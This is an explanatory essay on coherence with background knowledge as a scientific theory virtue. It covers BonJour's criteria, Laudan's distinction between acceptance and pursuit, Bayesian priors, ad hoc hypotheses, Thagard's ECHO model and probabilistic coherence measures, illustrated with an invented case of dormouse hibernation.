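# Coherence with background knowledge as a theory virtue and a guide to which scientific theories are worth pursuing

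## What it means for a theory to cohere with background knowledge

Coherence with background knowledge is the degree to which a theory fits the theories, findings and methods that scientists accept when they judge it. Many philosophers count it among the theory virtues, the features that supposedly make one theory better than another, such as simplicity and breadth of scope. Some take it as a reason to believe a theory, while others see it as a mere convenience or a bias that preserves old mistakes. Some more recent work treats it as a reason to start investigating a theory that nobody yet has grounds to believe.

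An invented case illustrates coherence with background knowledge. A colony of dormice near a village begins to hibernate three weeks later than colonies in the surrounding woods. One zoologist attributes the delay to the street lamps. Many mammals time their seasonal changes by melatonin, a hormone whose nightly release tracks the length of the night, and light at night suppresses it. Another zoologist attributes the delay to an undiscovered property of the soil that delays hibernation in dormice and has no other known effect. Neither hypothesis contradicts anything in physics, chemistry or zoology, and either would explain the delay.

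Yet only the lamp hypothesis is connected to the rest of science. From it and known physiology, a zoologist can infer that the village dormice should have less melatonin at night, and that lamps with little blue light should delay them less. The soil hypothesis implies nothing beyond the delay that prompted it, and it is consistent with background knowledge only because it is unrelated to that knowledge. Coherence requires more than consistency, because inferences and explanations must also link the new claim to the old ones. The lamp hypothesis could still be false, since the villagers may be causing the delay by feeding the dormice.

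Claims can also be consistent but cohere poorly. *Coherence and probability* gives an example: this bird is a raven, this bird is black, and some but very few ravens are black. All three can be true at once, but anyone who believed the first and third would be surprised by the second.

### BonJour's criteria, inside a theory and outside it

The philosopher Laurence BonJour gave the best-known account of coherence. In 1985 he defended a coherence theory of justification, on which a belief is justified by its place in a system of mutually supporting beliefs, rather than by a foundation of beliefs that need no support. In *Epistemic Evaluation in the Context of Pursuit and in the Argumentative Approach*, Šešelja sets out BonJour's criteria for coherence and adapts them to scientific theories.

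BonJour began with consistency. He held that a system containing a logical contradiction is not coherent at all, though he conceded that this may be too strict. Probabilistic inconsistency is a milder fault, in which a system contains a claim and also the claim that the first is extremely improbable. The ravens example has roughly this problem. How serious the inconsistency is depends on how many such conflicts there are and how improbable the claims are, and BonJour doubted that any system could avoid them altogether.

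His next criterion is inferential density. Coherence rises with the number and strength of the inferential connections among a system's parts, and falls when the system breaks up into weakly connected subsystems. BonJour's last criterion is that coherence falls as unexplained anomalies accumulate. An anomaly is a fact or event, especially a recurring pattern, that the system includes but that nothing else in the system can explain. Both dormouse hypotheses improve zoology by this measure, since each would remove an anomaly, but they differ in inferential density.

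BonJour was writing about a person's beliefs, and theories differ from those in two respects. First, a scientist can work with a theory she does not believe, so Šešelja and Christian Straßer, in a joint chapter, refer to "cognitive systems" instead of belief systems. Second, one person's beliefs about lenses and planets belong to a single system, whereas optics and astronomy are separate theories that may support or conflict with each other. Each criterion of coherence therefore applies both internally, to the parts of one theory, and externally, to its relation to the rest of accepted science.

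| BonJour's criterion | Internal coherence | External coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | The theory does not contain both a claim and its negation | No established theory contains the negation of one of its claims |
| Probabilistic consistency | Nothing in the theory makes one of its own claims extremely improbable | No established theory makes one of its claims extremely improbable |
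| Inferential density | Many strong inferences connect its parts | Inferences connect it to other relevant established theories |
| Few unexplained anomalies | Its principles explain the facts that it includes | It can explain the facts in its domain that other fields have established |

Šešelja distinguishes internal from external consistency, and internal from external density. The last row extends this distinction, but less clearly, because a fact often becomes a problem for a theory when another field establishes it. For density, a missing link to another theory counts against a theory only when scientists consider the two relevant to each other, for instance because they explain some of the same things or because one should deepen the other. A theory of hibernation, for example, doesn't need a connection to superconductors.

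Internal and external inconsistency occur separately in real science. Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom was internally inconsistent because it combined principles of classical electrodynamics with quantum principles that contradicted them. Quantum mechanics and general relativity contradict each other, so the inconsistency is external to each theory, and physicists have kept both despite it.

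External conflict includes two very different cases: conflict with the framework a theory is meant to replace and conflict with an established theory in another field. Copernicus and Galileo contradicted Aristotelian physics, which was part of the framework they wanted to replace. A serious challenger can hardly avoid this kind of conflict, which disappears if the challenger wins. Šešelja therefore holds that conflict with a dominant rival should not count against a young theory when scientists are only deciding whether to work on it. Conflict with an established theory in another field is harder to dismiss, because it remains even if the new theory defeats its rival.

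These criteria fall well short of a measure of coherence. *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* quotes BonJour's admission that his account "is a long way from being as definitive as desirable", and he later called the precise nature of coherence an unsolved problem. This hardly matters for the dormice, because one hypothesis has connections and the other has none. It matters a good deal when one theory has more connections and its rival has fewer conflicts, because the criteria include no way to weigh connections against conflicts.

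### Where coherence sits among the theory virtues

Most modern lists of theory virtues go back to Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of scientific revolutions, whose critics had accused him of making theory choice irrational. His 1977 paper *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* lists five characteristics of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. A fruitful theory, for Kuhn, discloses new phenomena or unnoticed relationships among known ones. He wrote that these characteristics and others like them "provide the shared basis for theory choice". External coherence is part of consistency, which for Kuhn includes both freedom from self-contradiction and agreement with other accepted theories. He also thought that the values could conflict and that no algorithm settles the choice when they do.

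Michael Keas (2017), in *Systematizing the theoretical virtues*, gives external coherence an entry of its own. He recognises twelve virtues and sorts them into four classes:

- **Evidential:** evidential accuracy, causal adequacy, explanatory depth.
- **Coherential:** internal consistency, internal coherence, universal coherence.
- **Aesthetic:** beauty, simplicity, unification.
- **Diachronic** (virtues that show only over time): durability, fruitfulness, applicability.

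Keas uses "internal coherence" more narrowly than in the table above. He means that a theory's components form a plausible whole, without ad hoc hypotheses, which are assumptions added only to save the theory from a difficulty. He calls external coherence "universal coherence". His example of a theory that lacked it is steady-state cosmology, the mid-twentieth-century rival of the big bang. The theory posited that new matter was continually created, which kept the average density of an eternal universe constant. Most physicists thought this conflicted with the conservation of matter and energy.

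Keas's definition of universal coherence is too permissive. A theory meets it by fitting well with other warranted beliefs *or* by not being obviously contrary to them, and the soil hypothesis passes on the second condition. Mohammadian (2025), in *Theoretical Virtues, Truth, and the Epistemic Aim of Scientific Theorizing*, fixes this by allowing degrees. External consistency may be merely logical, but a theory has more of it when it explains a well-established theory or is explained by one. Terms vary throughout this literature. *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (2024) groups under "universal consistency" what one philosopher calls "contextual consistency" and another calls "coherence."

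Three other virtues are easy to confuse with external coherence. One is simplicity, which Keas defines as explaining the same facts as a rival with less theoretical content. Mohammadian cites a standard division of simplicity into the number and conciseness of a theory's principles and the number of kinds of entity it posits. The soil hypothesis is simpler on the first count, because it has one short principle and the lamp hypothesis needs a chain that runs from lamps through hormones to seasons, but the lamp hypothesis is simpler on the second, because everything in that chain is already known. Neither count measures how well a hypothesis connects with physiology.

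*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) argues that external coherence adds no independent value once a theory is internally coherent, accurate about past data and concise. The dormouse example suggests why this could be right. The lamp hypothesis relies on mechanisms already known from endocrinology, so adding it to the whole of science takes about a sentence, while the soil hypothesis needs a new property and a new way for dormice to respond to it. If science as a whole has to be concise, fit with background knowledge looks like a form of conciseness. But scientists usually compare theories one at a time, and a single theory can be concise without being connected to background knowledge.

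A theory unifies when it explains more kinds of facts than a rival does with the same theoretical content. The lamp hypothesis coheres with background knowledge but doesn't unify much, because it explains only one delay in one colony. Heliocentrism traced several puzzling features of planetary motion to the Earth's motion, but it clashed badly with the physics of its day. *The Virtues of Pursuit-Worthy Speculation* (2023) holds that unifying power ensures coherence, both within a theory and with background knowledge. "Ensures" seems too strong given the heliocentric case, but unifying power does tend to bring coherence. The facts that a theory ties together often come from established science, and each tie is an external connection.

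Coherence with background knowledge differs from conservatism, the preference for changing accepted beliefs as little as possible. Neither dormouse hypothesis requires anyone to give up a belief, so both fully satisfy conservatism, yet one coheres far better than the other. The two preferences can also conflict. If an entrenched theory conflicts with neighbouring theories, replacing it may make science as a whole more coherent, even though doing so changes many accepted beliefs. Keas follows the philosopher Helen Longino in rejecting "conservatism" as a name for universal coherence.

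### Acceptance, pursuit and the problem of innovation

A zoologist can spend a winter measuring melatonin in dormice without believing that the lamps are to blame, as long as she thinks the idea is worth investigating. The philosopher Larry Laudan made this difference prominent in 1977, when he distinguished two contexts in which scientists appraise theories. In the context of acceptance, they choose which of several competing theories to treat as if it were true. In the context of pursuit, they decide which theories to develop, apply or test. A theory that deserves such work is pursuit-worthy, even if it is, in Laudan's words, "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief" than its rivals.

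Laudan drew the distinction to address a puzzle known as the problem of innovation, which Fischer (2026) presents in *Scientific Promise*. Standards for accepting a theory ought to be demanding. A new theory has had less testing and elaboration than the established one, so it does worse by those standards. But if scientists worked only on the theory that did best, no new theory could collect the support it needs to compete. Science therefore seems to advance only because some people act against good reasons. An older generation of philosophers, including Hans Reichenbach, accepted this. They thought that psychologists, sociologists and historians should study how theories develop, while philosophers assessed finished theories.

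Scientists can reasonably pursue a theory before they should accept it, as cases from chemistry and medicine show. When John Dalton proposed his atomic theory, the dominant theory of elective affinities had a century of support. It held that elements bond more readily with some elements than with others, and it explained many phenomena. Dalton's theory had serious problems, but it predicted that substances combine in definite ratios and multiples of them. This gave chemists the task of working out relative atomic weights from the weights of elements in compounds. More recently, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's early theory that bacteria cause peptic ulcers was worth investigating, even though much of the research at the time still favoured stomach acid as the cause.

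Laudan's solution was to use different criteria for acceptance and pursuit. Acceptance depends on how many significant problems a theory has solved in total, and pursuit depends on the rate at which it is solving new ones. He held that it is always rational to pursue a research tradition with a higher rate than its rivals. Fischer objects that a theory has a rate of progress only after somebody has worked on it, so the criterion cannot explain why the first person did. Šešelja adds that only one tradition at a time can have the highest rate, while several may deserve work at once. Laudan offered his criterion as sufficient but not necessary, so there may be other grounds for pursuit, but the criterion does not identify them.

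Whether a theory is worth pursuing depends on more than how well supported it is. Ernan McMullin observed that a theory's potential for further research doesn't indicate how well supported it is, and that some of the best-established theories have very little potential left. In *The rationality of scientific reasoning in the context of pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer propose a general formula, on which it is rational for someone to pursue something if and only if doing so is conducive to a certain set of goals. The formula has almost no content until someone specifies who is pursuing what and for which goals, and it is useful because it makes those details explicit. A theory may be worth pursuing for a discipline but not for a particular scientist with the wrong training. Two laboratories can therefore work on incompatible theories without disagreeing.

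External coherence plays different roles in accepting a theory and in pursuing one. *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) places it among the stricter evidential standards that scientists apply before accepting an idea, and describes the use of virtues in judging pursuit as opportunistic. That seems right about acceptance, but it makes coherence look like an awkward guide to which new theories to pursue. Šešelja notes that the theories of Galileo and Dalton were at first less coherent than the ones they challenged. A scientist who chose projects by present coherence would have passed over both. Defenders of coherence as a guide to pursuit therefore appeal to potential coherence, meaning signs that an undeveloped theory could become highly coherent.

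### What "epistemic" means

Much of the argument over coherence takes the form of a question about whether it is an epistemic virtue or merely a practical one. Mohammadian separates three meanings of the word, which authors often use without saying which they intend:

1. **Related to truth.** A virtue is epistemic if it bears on whether a theory is true or false.
2. **Related to knowledge.** A virtue is epistemic if it helps to produce justified true belief, either by promoting truth or by supplying justification for scientists' decisions.
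3. **Related to understanding.** A virtue is epistemic if it helps people to understand the world, which depends partly on what human minds find intelligible.

Two philosophers who disagree about whether the lamp hypothesis's fit with endocrinology is epistemic may only be using the word in different senses. One, using the truth-related sense, says that it is not, because it does not make the hypothesis more probable. The other, using the sense related to understanding, says that it is, because it lets zoologists see how the delay fits with everything else they know about mammals. Philosophers who want to be unambiguous call a feature truth-conducive when they mean that it makes a theory more likely to be true.

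Scientific realists, who think that successful theories are at least approximately true, tend to hold that virtues such as coherence are truth-conducive, meaning that theories with them are more likely to be true. Bas van Fraassen, the best-known critic of realism, regards most of these virtues as pragmatic. He says they supply "reasons for using a theory, or contemplating it", whether or not anyone thinks it true. In *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, Tulodziecki rejects the choice between these views. She counts a virtue as epistemic if it helps promote science's epistemic goals, and she thinks there are several, so a virtue can be epistemic without being truth-conducive. Pursuing a theory involves using and contemplating it, so a philosopher could agree with van Fraassen that coherence is no evidence of truth and still advise scientists to start with the theory that coheres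 best with background knowledge.

Such advice rests on a defeasible reason, one that supports a conclusion but that further information (a defeater) can outweigh or cancel. In *Cosmic Conundrums, Common Origins, and Omnivorous Constraints*, Duerr and Wolf (2025) say that a hypothesis that accounts for many established constraints at once deserves further work, "assuming no overriding shortcomings in other regards". Suppose a survey of the next valley, which has no street lamps, finds dormice that hibernate just as late as the ones in the village. The lamp hypothesis still fits endocrinology exactly as well, but the case for spending a winter on it is much weaker.

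## The view that coherence is a reason to believe a theory

Many philosophers hold that fit with background knowledge makes a theory more likely to be true. On their view, the lamp hypothesis is more probable than the soil hypothesis even before anyone has measured melatonin in dormice. The basic argument is that scientists accept physiology because they have a great deal of evidence for it. That evidence counts against a hypothesis that contradicts physiology, and some of it supports a hypothesis that physiology would lead us to expect.

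### Conservatism and inherited evidence

Quine and Ullian, in *The Web of Belief* (1978), put conservatism first among five virtues of a hypothesis, ahead of modesty, simplicity, generality and refutability. A new hypothesis may have to conflict with some earlier beliefs, but the fewer it conflicts with, the more plausible it is, other things being equal. Their example is an amateur magician who names the card that a friend has drawn. He would hardly have risked a guess that works one time in fifty-two, and he is unlikely to have marked the cards, because they belong to the friend. Accepting that he is telepathic would overturn a large part of what she believes about the world, whereas accepting that he used sleight of hand means giving up only her belief that she would have noticed, so sleight of hand is the most conservative hypothesis.

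Quine and Ullian give two arguments for conservatism. First, giving up a belief means giving up the evidence behind it, so a conservative change wastes as little evidence as possible. Second, a long leap from present beliefs magnifies any error of direction, whereas short steps offer "limited liability" and leave more options open for what to try next. They grant that the truth may be very far from what anyone now believes, in which case a conservative inquirer may need many steps to cover the distance of one rash leap.

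Only the argument about evidence gives a reason to believe the conservative hypothesis. Limited liability is good advice about how to revise beliefs, but it would be good advice even if every current theory were badly wrong, so it can't show that the hypothesis is true. The argument about evidence supports keeping an old belief only to the extent that there was evidence for it, so it gives little support to a belief that scientists hold mostly from habit.

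The argument applies even to scientific revolutions. Einstein's special theory of relativity did away with the ether, the medium that physicists thought filled empty space, and with much older ideas about space and time. But its predictions differ noticeably from Newton's only in extreme conditions, such as enormous speeds, so the centuries of evidence for Newtonian mechanics also fit Einstein's theory. A new theory of this kind, Quine and Ullian write, "inherits the evidence of the old theory rather than having to overcome it". Inherited evidence cannot show that the new theory is better than the old one, since it fits both, but it does remove a handicap that most radical theories have.

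Ernan McMullin defended external consistency on historical grounds. He regarded empirical fit as the primary virtue of a theory and the other virtues as complements to it. Keas reports that he classed external consistency as a "contextual" virtue, along with consistency with deeper metaphysical principles. In a 1983 essay on values in science, McMullin argued that scientists learned to value such features through long experience of which theories succeeded. One of his examples was steady-state cosmology, which conflicted with conservation laws. Cosmologists rejected it mainly because of observations, however, especially the 1965 discovery of the microwave radiation left over from a hot early universe. The case fits McMullin's view, but his argument depends on how often externally consistent theories have turned out better than inconsistent ones, and a few well-chosen cases cannot establish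 that.

### BonJour's argument from lasting coherence

In 1985, BonJour tried to show, without relying on the record of science, that coherence leads to truth. He appealed to observation to answer the old objection that a good novel can be as coherent as a true history. Many beliefs arise without inference, as when someone looks up and finds herself believing that there is a squirrel on the wall. BonJour called such beliefs cognitively spontaneous. He held that a system of beliefs is justified only if it counts a reasonable variety of them as reliable, so the system has to keep taking in beliefs that its holder did not choose.

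The argument then runs as follows:

1. New spontaneous beliefs keep arriving, and any of them may conflict with the rest of the system.
2. If the system misdescribes the world, such conflicts should be common, and the system should either lose its coherence or need constant revision.
3. A system that stays coherent and fairly stable over a long period therefore calls for an explanation.
4. The best explanation is that facts of the kind the system describes are causing the spontaneous beliefs, so that the system roughly matches the world.

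Luck could also explain the coherence, but this explanation becomes less credible the longer the coherence lasts. Another possibility is that a deceiver feeds people false but orderly experiences. BonJour thought this improbable even before considering any evidence, because a deceiver could produce endless kinds of experience, few of which would look like the effects of a stable world. His critics found this the weakest part of the argument, since it is hard to see where anyone could get such a probability.

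A novel fails BonJour's test because nothing a reader observes can make it less coherent. False scientific theories can do better. Newtonian mechanics remained highly coherent through two centuries of observation, even though it was wrong about space, time and gravity. But it was very accurate over the range astronomers and engineers had tested. Lasting coherence is therefore at most evidence that a theory is approximately true within the range where observations could have conflicted with it.

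BonJour later abandoned coherentism, and in 1999 he called it "pretty obviously untenable, indeed hopeless" (quoted in *Coherentism*). One of his reasons was that a person must know what she believes before she can judge whether her beliefs cohere, and coherence cannot justify that knowledge without circular reasoning. This is a serious problem for the claim that all justification comes from coherence, but much less serious for a scientist, who can treat observations as credible from the start and ask only whether coherence adds any justification. Later defenders of coherence in science mostly claim only that it adds some, although this weaker claim also faces objections from probability theory.

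### Background knowledge as prior probability

The clearest version of the weaker claim uses Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Wesley Salmon developed it in 1990. Like Kuhn, Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, thought that scientists do more than check a theory's predictions, and he thought that Bayes's theorem could represent much of the rest. Let T be a theory, B the background knowledge and E some new evidence. Then:

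$$P(T \mid E, B) = \frac{P(T \mid B)\,P(E \mid T, B)}{P(T \mid B)\,P(E \mid T, B) + P(\neg T \mid B)\,P(E \mid \neg T, B)}$$

The left-hand side is the probability of the theory given the evidence. P(T | B) is the prior probability, the theory's probability given background knowledge alone. The remaining quantities are the probabilities of the evidence if the theory is true and if it is false. External coherence affects the result mainly through the prior.

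Suppose the village switches off its lamps for a winter and the dormice hibernate on time. Say this result has a probability of 0.8 if the lamps were causing the delay and 0.08 if they were not, so it is ten times more likely if the lamp hypothesis is true. A zoologist who knows about melatonin might give the hypothesis a prior probability of 0.2. The result raises her probability to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.064), or about 0.71. A zoologist in 1880, who knew of no way for light to affect hibernation, might have given it a prior of 0.002. The same result raises his probability only to 0.0016 ÷ (0.0016 + 0.07984), or about 0.02. To become as confident as she is, he would need a result about 1,250 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

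The gap closes if the experiment keeps working. The table assumes that each winter is an independent test with the same probabilities.

| Winters with the lamps off and no delay | Probability from a prior of 0.2 | Probability from a prior of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.9996 | 0.95 |

As evidence accumulates, scientists who started with different prior probabilities come to agree, which Bayesians call the washing out of the priors. Salmon points out that this requires them to agree about how probable the evidence is on each hypothesis. Washing out also answers the worry that priors are imprecise, since rough priors are good enough when evidence is plentiful. Coherence with background knowledge therefore makes the most difference when evidence is scarce, as it nearly always is for a new theory.

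The argument now depends on where the priors come from. Many Bayesians treat them as personal degrees of belief, and Salmon observes that the mathematics then allows a scientist to assign a low prior because she has a hangover. He proposes that a prior should be a scientist's best estimate of how often hypotheses of that kind succeed. One guide to that estimate is the hypothesis's logical relations to accepted laws. For example, Immanuel Velikovsky's *Worlds in Collision* explained biblical events, such as the parting of the Red Sea, by planetary upheavals. These would violate basic laws of physics, including the conservation of angular momentum, so the hypothesis starts with a prior near zero.

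Analogy is another guide. When large doses of saccharin gave rats bladder cancer, the physiological similarity of rats and humans made it plausible that saccharin was dangerous to people too. Salmon says that logical relations show how well a hypothesis fits deductively with existing knowledge, whereas analogy shows how well it fits inductively. Such a fit can disappear when background knowledge changes, even if the original data stay the same. Toxicologists later found that the rats' tumours arose through a mechanism peculiar to rats, and the US government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000.

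Salmon also describes a case in which priors went wrong. Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1800, but Hans Christian Oersted did not discover until 1820 that an electric current moves a compass needle. Physicists already knew that a static charge has no effect on a needle. They also expected any force to act towards the wire, but the actual force acts around it. Salmon blames the delay partly on metaphysical commitments that went back to Descartes. Oersted looked for the effect because he was drawn to *Naturphilosophie*, a German philosophical movement that regarded the forces of nature as deeply connected. The fact about static charge was a respectable reason for a low prior, unlike the metaphysics, but physicists at the time could not easily have separated the two. If a low prior discourages people from collecting evidence, there will be no evidence to correct it.

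### Ad hoc hypotheses as incoherent ones

Scientists routinely distrust ad hoc hypotheses, and one explanation for this supports the view that coherence is a reason for belief. For example, if the Earth orbits the sun, the nearer stars should seem to shift position over the year, an effect called parallax. Astronomers in Copernicus's time saw no shift. Copernicans replied that the stars were too far away for it to be visible. Salmon calls this reply ad hoc and therefore implausible. In *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, Schindler tries to explain what is wrong with such replies.

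On a common view, a hypothesis is ad hoc if it has no support apart from the evidence it was meant to explain. Schindler rejects this view, partly because of Neptune. In the 1840s, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by positing an unseen planet. The hypothesis had no independent support until astronomers found Neptune in 1846, yet there is no sign that anyone called it ad hoc. Many physicists did consider the Higgs mechanism, which gives elementary particles their mass, ad hoc, partly because they had to enter the particle masses by hand instead of deriving them. The discovery of the Higgs boson gave the mechanism independent support but left the features they had objected to as arbitrary as before.

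Schindler proposes instead that a hypothesis introduced to save a theory is ad hoc if it coheres neither with that theory nor with accepted background theories. A theory coheres with the hypothesis only if it provides a good reason to believe the hypothesis, and the reason is good only if the theory has empirical support of its own. Without this requirement, anyone could keep an arbitrary hypothesis from counting as ad hoc by inventing a theory that implies it.

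The planets Mercury and Venus illustrate the definition. Seen from the Earth, Mercury never appears more than about 28 degrees from the sun, and Venus never more than about 47. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, reproduced this by requiring the centres of the small circles carrying these planets to stay on the line between the Earth and the sun. Nothing else in his theory or in the physics of his day gave a reason for this rule. In Copernicus's system, the two planets cannot appear further from the sun because their orbits lie inside the Earth's. McMullin had earlier interpreted Copernicus as arguing that a theory that makes causal sense of many such features is more likely to be true than one that leaves them unexplained.

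The definition fits the Copernican claim about distant stars less well. Newtonian mechanics and the orbit of Uranus together gave astronomers a reason to believe in another planet. The Copernican system and the missing parallax likewise gave earlier astronomers a reason to believe that the stars were very far away. If that kind of reason is enough, neither hypothesis is ad hoc. Schindler counts the claim about the stars as ad hoc because it did not cohere with the accepted theories of the time, whereas astronomers in the 1840s had no theoretical objection to another planet. External coherence therefore distinguishes the two cases, but it counted against the claim about the stars, which was true.

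Schindler thinks that evidence justifies a hypothesis and that coherence makes this support stronger or weaker. This position is called weak foundationalism and differs from BonJour's coherentism. In his book *Theoretical Virtues in Science* (2018), he uses the same account of ad hocness in an "argument from coherence" for scientific realism. That argument also depends on the claim that coherent hypotheses are true more often. Scientists' dislike of ad hoc hypotheses doesn't prove this claim, because they may dislike them for some other reason. *Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, for instance, defines an ad hoc solution as one that has no explanation behind it or does not diagnose the problem, and such a solution is unsatisfying whether or not it is true.

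### Thagard's explanatory coherence and ECHO

Bayesians need a probability for every theory and for the evidence on every theory, and scientists seldom have them. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Paul Thagard offers a way to do without the numbers. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, sets out seven principles for judging which claims to accept:

1. Symmetry: if one proposition coheres with another, the second coheres with the first, and the same goes for incoherence.
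2. Explanation: a hypothesis coheres with whatever it helps to explain, and with the other hypotheses that it needs for the explanation. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these connections are.
3. Analogy: if similar hypotheses explain similar facts, the hypotheses cohere with each other, and so do the facts.
4. Data priority: reports of observations have some acceptability of their own.
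5. Contradiction: propositions that contradict each other incohere.
6. Competition: two hypotheses that explain the same fact incohere, unless one helps to explain the other or they work together in an explanation.
7. Acceptability: how acceptable a proposition is depends on its coherence with all the others, and it falls if many relevant observations remain unexplained.

Thagard's original 1989 list did not include the competition principle. He added it later for cases such as the extinction of the dinosaurs, where a meteorite and a fall in sea level could both have contributed, but scientists generally treat the two explanations as rivals.

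A computer program called ECHO applies the principles. A user lists the propositions, states which ones explain or contradict which, and marks the observations. ECHO turns each proposition into a node in a network, with a positive link between nodes that cohere and a negative link between nodes that incohere. Every node has an activation between −1 (rejection) and 1 (acceptance). All start at 0 except for a special evidence node, which stays at 1 and is linked to the observations. In each cycle, ECHO computes every node's net input, the sum of its neighbours' activations multiplied by the weights of the links. It then updates the node's activation *a*:

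$$a_{\text{new}} = 0.95\,a + \begin{cases} \text{net}\,(1 - a) & \text{if net} > 0 \\ \text{net}\,(a + 1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The 0.95 reflects a decay of 5 per cent per cycle. By default, positive links have a weight of 0.04 and negative links −0.06. Activation spreads from the evidence node to the observations, then to the hypotheses that explain them, while competing hypotheses lower each other's activation. The cycles continue until the activations stop changing.

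The dormouse example can be modelled as a small network. Suppose that both hypotheses explain the late hibernation, and that the lamp hypothesis also explains a new finding that the village dormice have little melatonin at night. With the default weights, the lamp hypothesis settles at about 0.51 and the soil hypothesis at about −0.17. Without the melatonin finding, both settle at about 0.17.

A slightly different network gives a worse result. Suppose nobody has measured melatonin in the village, and the user enters the known physiology as an accepted finding that the lamp hypothesis needs to explain the delay. Because this explanation uses two propositions, its links drop to half the normal weight, while the soil hypothesis explains the delay alone and keeps a link of full weight. The soil hypothesis now finishes slightly ahead, at about 0.20 against 0.16, helped by its isolation from the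 rest of science. The user could correct this by adding analogies with other mammals, but then the result depends on whether she thinks of them.

ECHO's best-known tests used real scientific arguments. In 1989 Thagard coded Antoine Lavoisier's case against phlogiston, the substance many chemists believed burning bodies give off. The network included eight observations about burning and metals turning into powdery oxides and back. The oxygen hypotheses explained seven and the phlogiston hypotheses three. When the network settled, it had accepted the oxygen hypotheses and rejected the phlogiston hypotheses. Thagard also coded Charles Darwin's argument in *On the Origin of Species*, including the analogy between natural selection and the breeding of domestic animals. The network accepted evolution by natural selection and rejected the separate creation of each species.

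An obvious objection is that the person who chose these inputs knew which theory had won. The list of propositions matters far more here than the numerical settings. If a user enters seven explained observations for one theory and three for the other, the outcome is easy to guess without running the program. Thagard reports about 1,000 runs on most of the major examples, with the weights and the decay varied between 0.01 and 0.1, and ECHO performed well as long as the positive links were weak relative to the negative ones.

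Defenders can reply that the inputs were not invented to suit the result. Thagard intends the explanation principle to cover only explanations that scientists have proposed, and the coded claims came from Lavoisier's and Darwin's writings. ECHO also makes each claim explicit, so a critic can dispute a particular link and run the program again. That is an advantage over a historian's general impression that one theory was more coherent.

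But Lavoisier and Darwin were advocates who chose the facts that suited them. A defender of phlogiston would have added that metals resemble one another because they all contain phlogiston, a resemblance that Lavoisier's theory did not explain. The runs therefore show that ECHO can reproduce the judgment of someone who accepts the winner's account of the evidence, but not that the winning theory was more coherent by a neutral standard, let alone that coherence led chemists to the truth. A better test would take its inputs from both sides, use coders who don't know the outcome, and include disputes in which the more coherent theory later turned out to be false.

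Even a fair comparison of two theories' coherence would not explain why the more coherent one should be true. The accepted oxygen hypotheses included the claim that pure air contains a "matter of fire", which chemists later abandoned. In *Coherence, Truth, and the Development of Scientific Knowledge*, Thagard (2006) argues that coherence does not always lead to truth, but that it leads to at least approximate truth when the explanations describe mechanisms. He holds that a theory is getting closer to the truth if it explains more and more phenomena and scientists keep finding deeper mechanisms beneath the ones it describes. The oxygen theory of combustion met both conditions, as chemists extended it to respiration and physicists eventually explained chemical bonds by the behaviour of electrons. These developments took well over a century, so a chemist choosing between oxygen and phlogiston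 in 1783 could not have used them as evidence.

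## The view that coherence is no evidence in its own right

Hartmann and Trpin (2023) note in *Why Coherence Matters* that fairy tales are highly coherent internally but have no connection to reality. BonJour answered this old objection by appealing to observation, but since the 1990s critics have relied more on probability theory than on fictional examples. They have found that the more coherent of two sets of claims is often no more likely to be true. Many of them would accept that background knowledge can make a theory more probable, but they deny that coherence adds any support beyond the evidence for the claims that cohere.

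### Adding claims to improve coherence

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield started this debate in 1994 with *What Price Coherence?* Their example is a detective who believes that several credible witnesses report seeing Mr Dunnit commit a murder, and that another credible witness reports seeing him 200 miles away at the time. She then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. Once she adds the twin to her beliefs, the rest fit together much better. But the enlarged set is true only if everything in the original set is true and Dunnit has a twin. If the probability that the original beliefs are all true is 0.5, and the probability that Dunnit has a twin given those beliefs is 0.9, the probability that the enlarged set is true is 0.45, so the detective's beliefs have become more coherent but less likely to all be true.

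Scientists do the same thing when they add a hypothesis to remove an anomaly. When astronomers posited an unseen planet to explain the orbit of Uranus, their beliefs became more coherent but less likely to all be true. Nobody would conclude that the astronomers made a mistake. Adding any belief that is less than certain lowers the probability that all the beliefs are true, whether or not it improves coherence.

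Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, accepted Klein and Warfield's proof but denied that it damages coherence theories, which concern the justification of particular beliefs. When the detective learns of the twin, her belief that Dunnit is guilty becomes more probable, even though her beliefs as a whole become less so. Cross (1999), in *Coherence and truth conducive justification*, argued that the result does not count against BonJour, because Klein and Warfield compared the probabilities of claims by themselves, while BonJour was interested in how probable claims are given that somebody believes them. Both replies seem right, but the result is still useful against anyone who thinks a theory can make up for extra assumptions simply by becoming more coherent.

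### Shogenji's measure

Klein and Warfield relied on an intuitive idea of coherence. In 1999 Tomoji Shogenji proposed a way to measure it:

$$C(A,B) = \frac{P(A \wedge B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

The numerator is the probability that both claims are true. The denominator is what that probability would be if the claims were independent. Independent claims therefore score 1, and claims that make each other more probable score above 1. For larger sets, the measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities.

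Suppose 100 dormice live in the village. Ten nest in the churchyard, ten eat yew berries, and eight do both. Sixty are female, sixty weigh more than 20 grams, and forty are both. Someone picks a dormouse at random. The table also includes a measure that Erik Olsson and David Glass proposed separately in 2002, which divides the probability that both claims are true by the probability that at least one is.

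| Claims about the dormouse | Probability of each | Probability of both | Shogenji's measure | Olsson and Glass's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It nests in the churchyard, and it eats yew berries | 0.1 | 0.08 | 8 | 0.67 |
| It is female, and it weighs more than 20 grams | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

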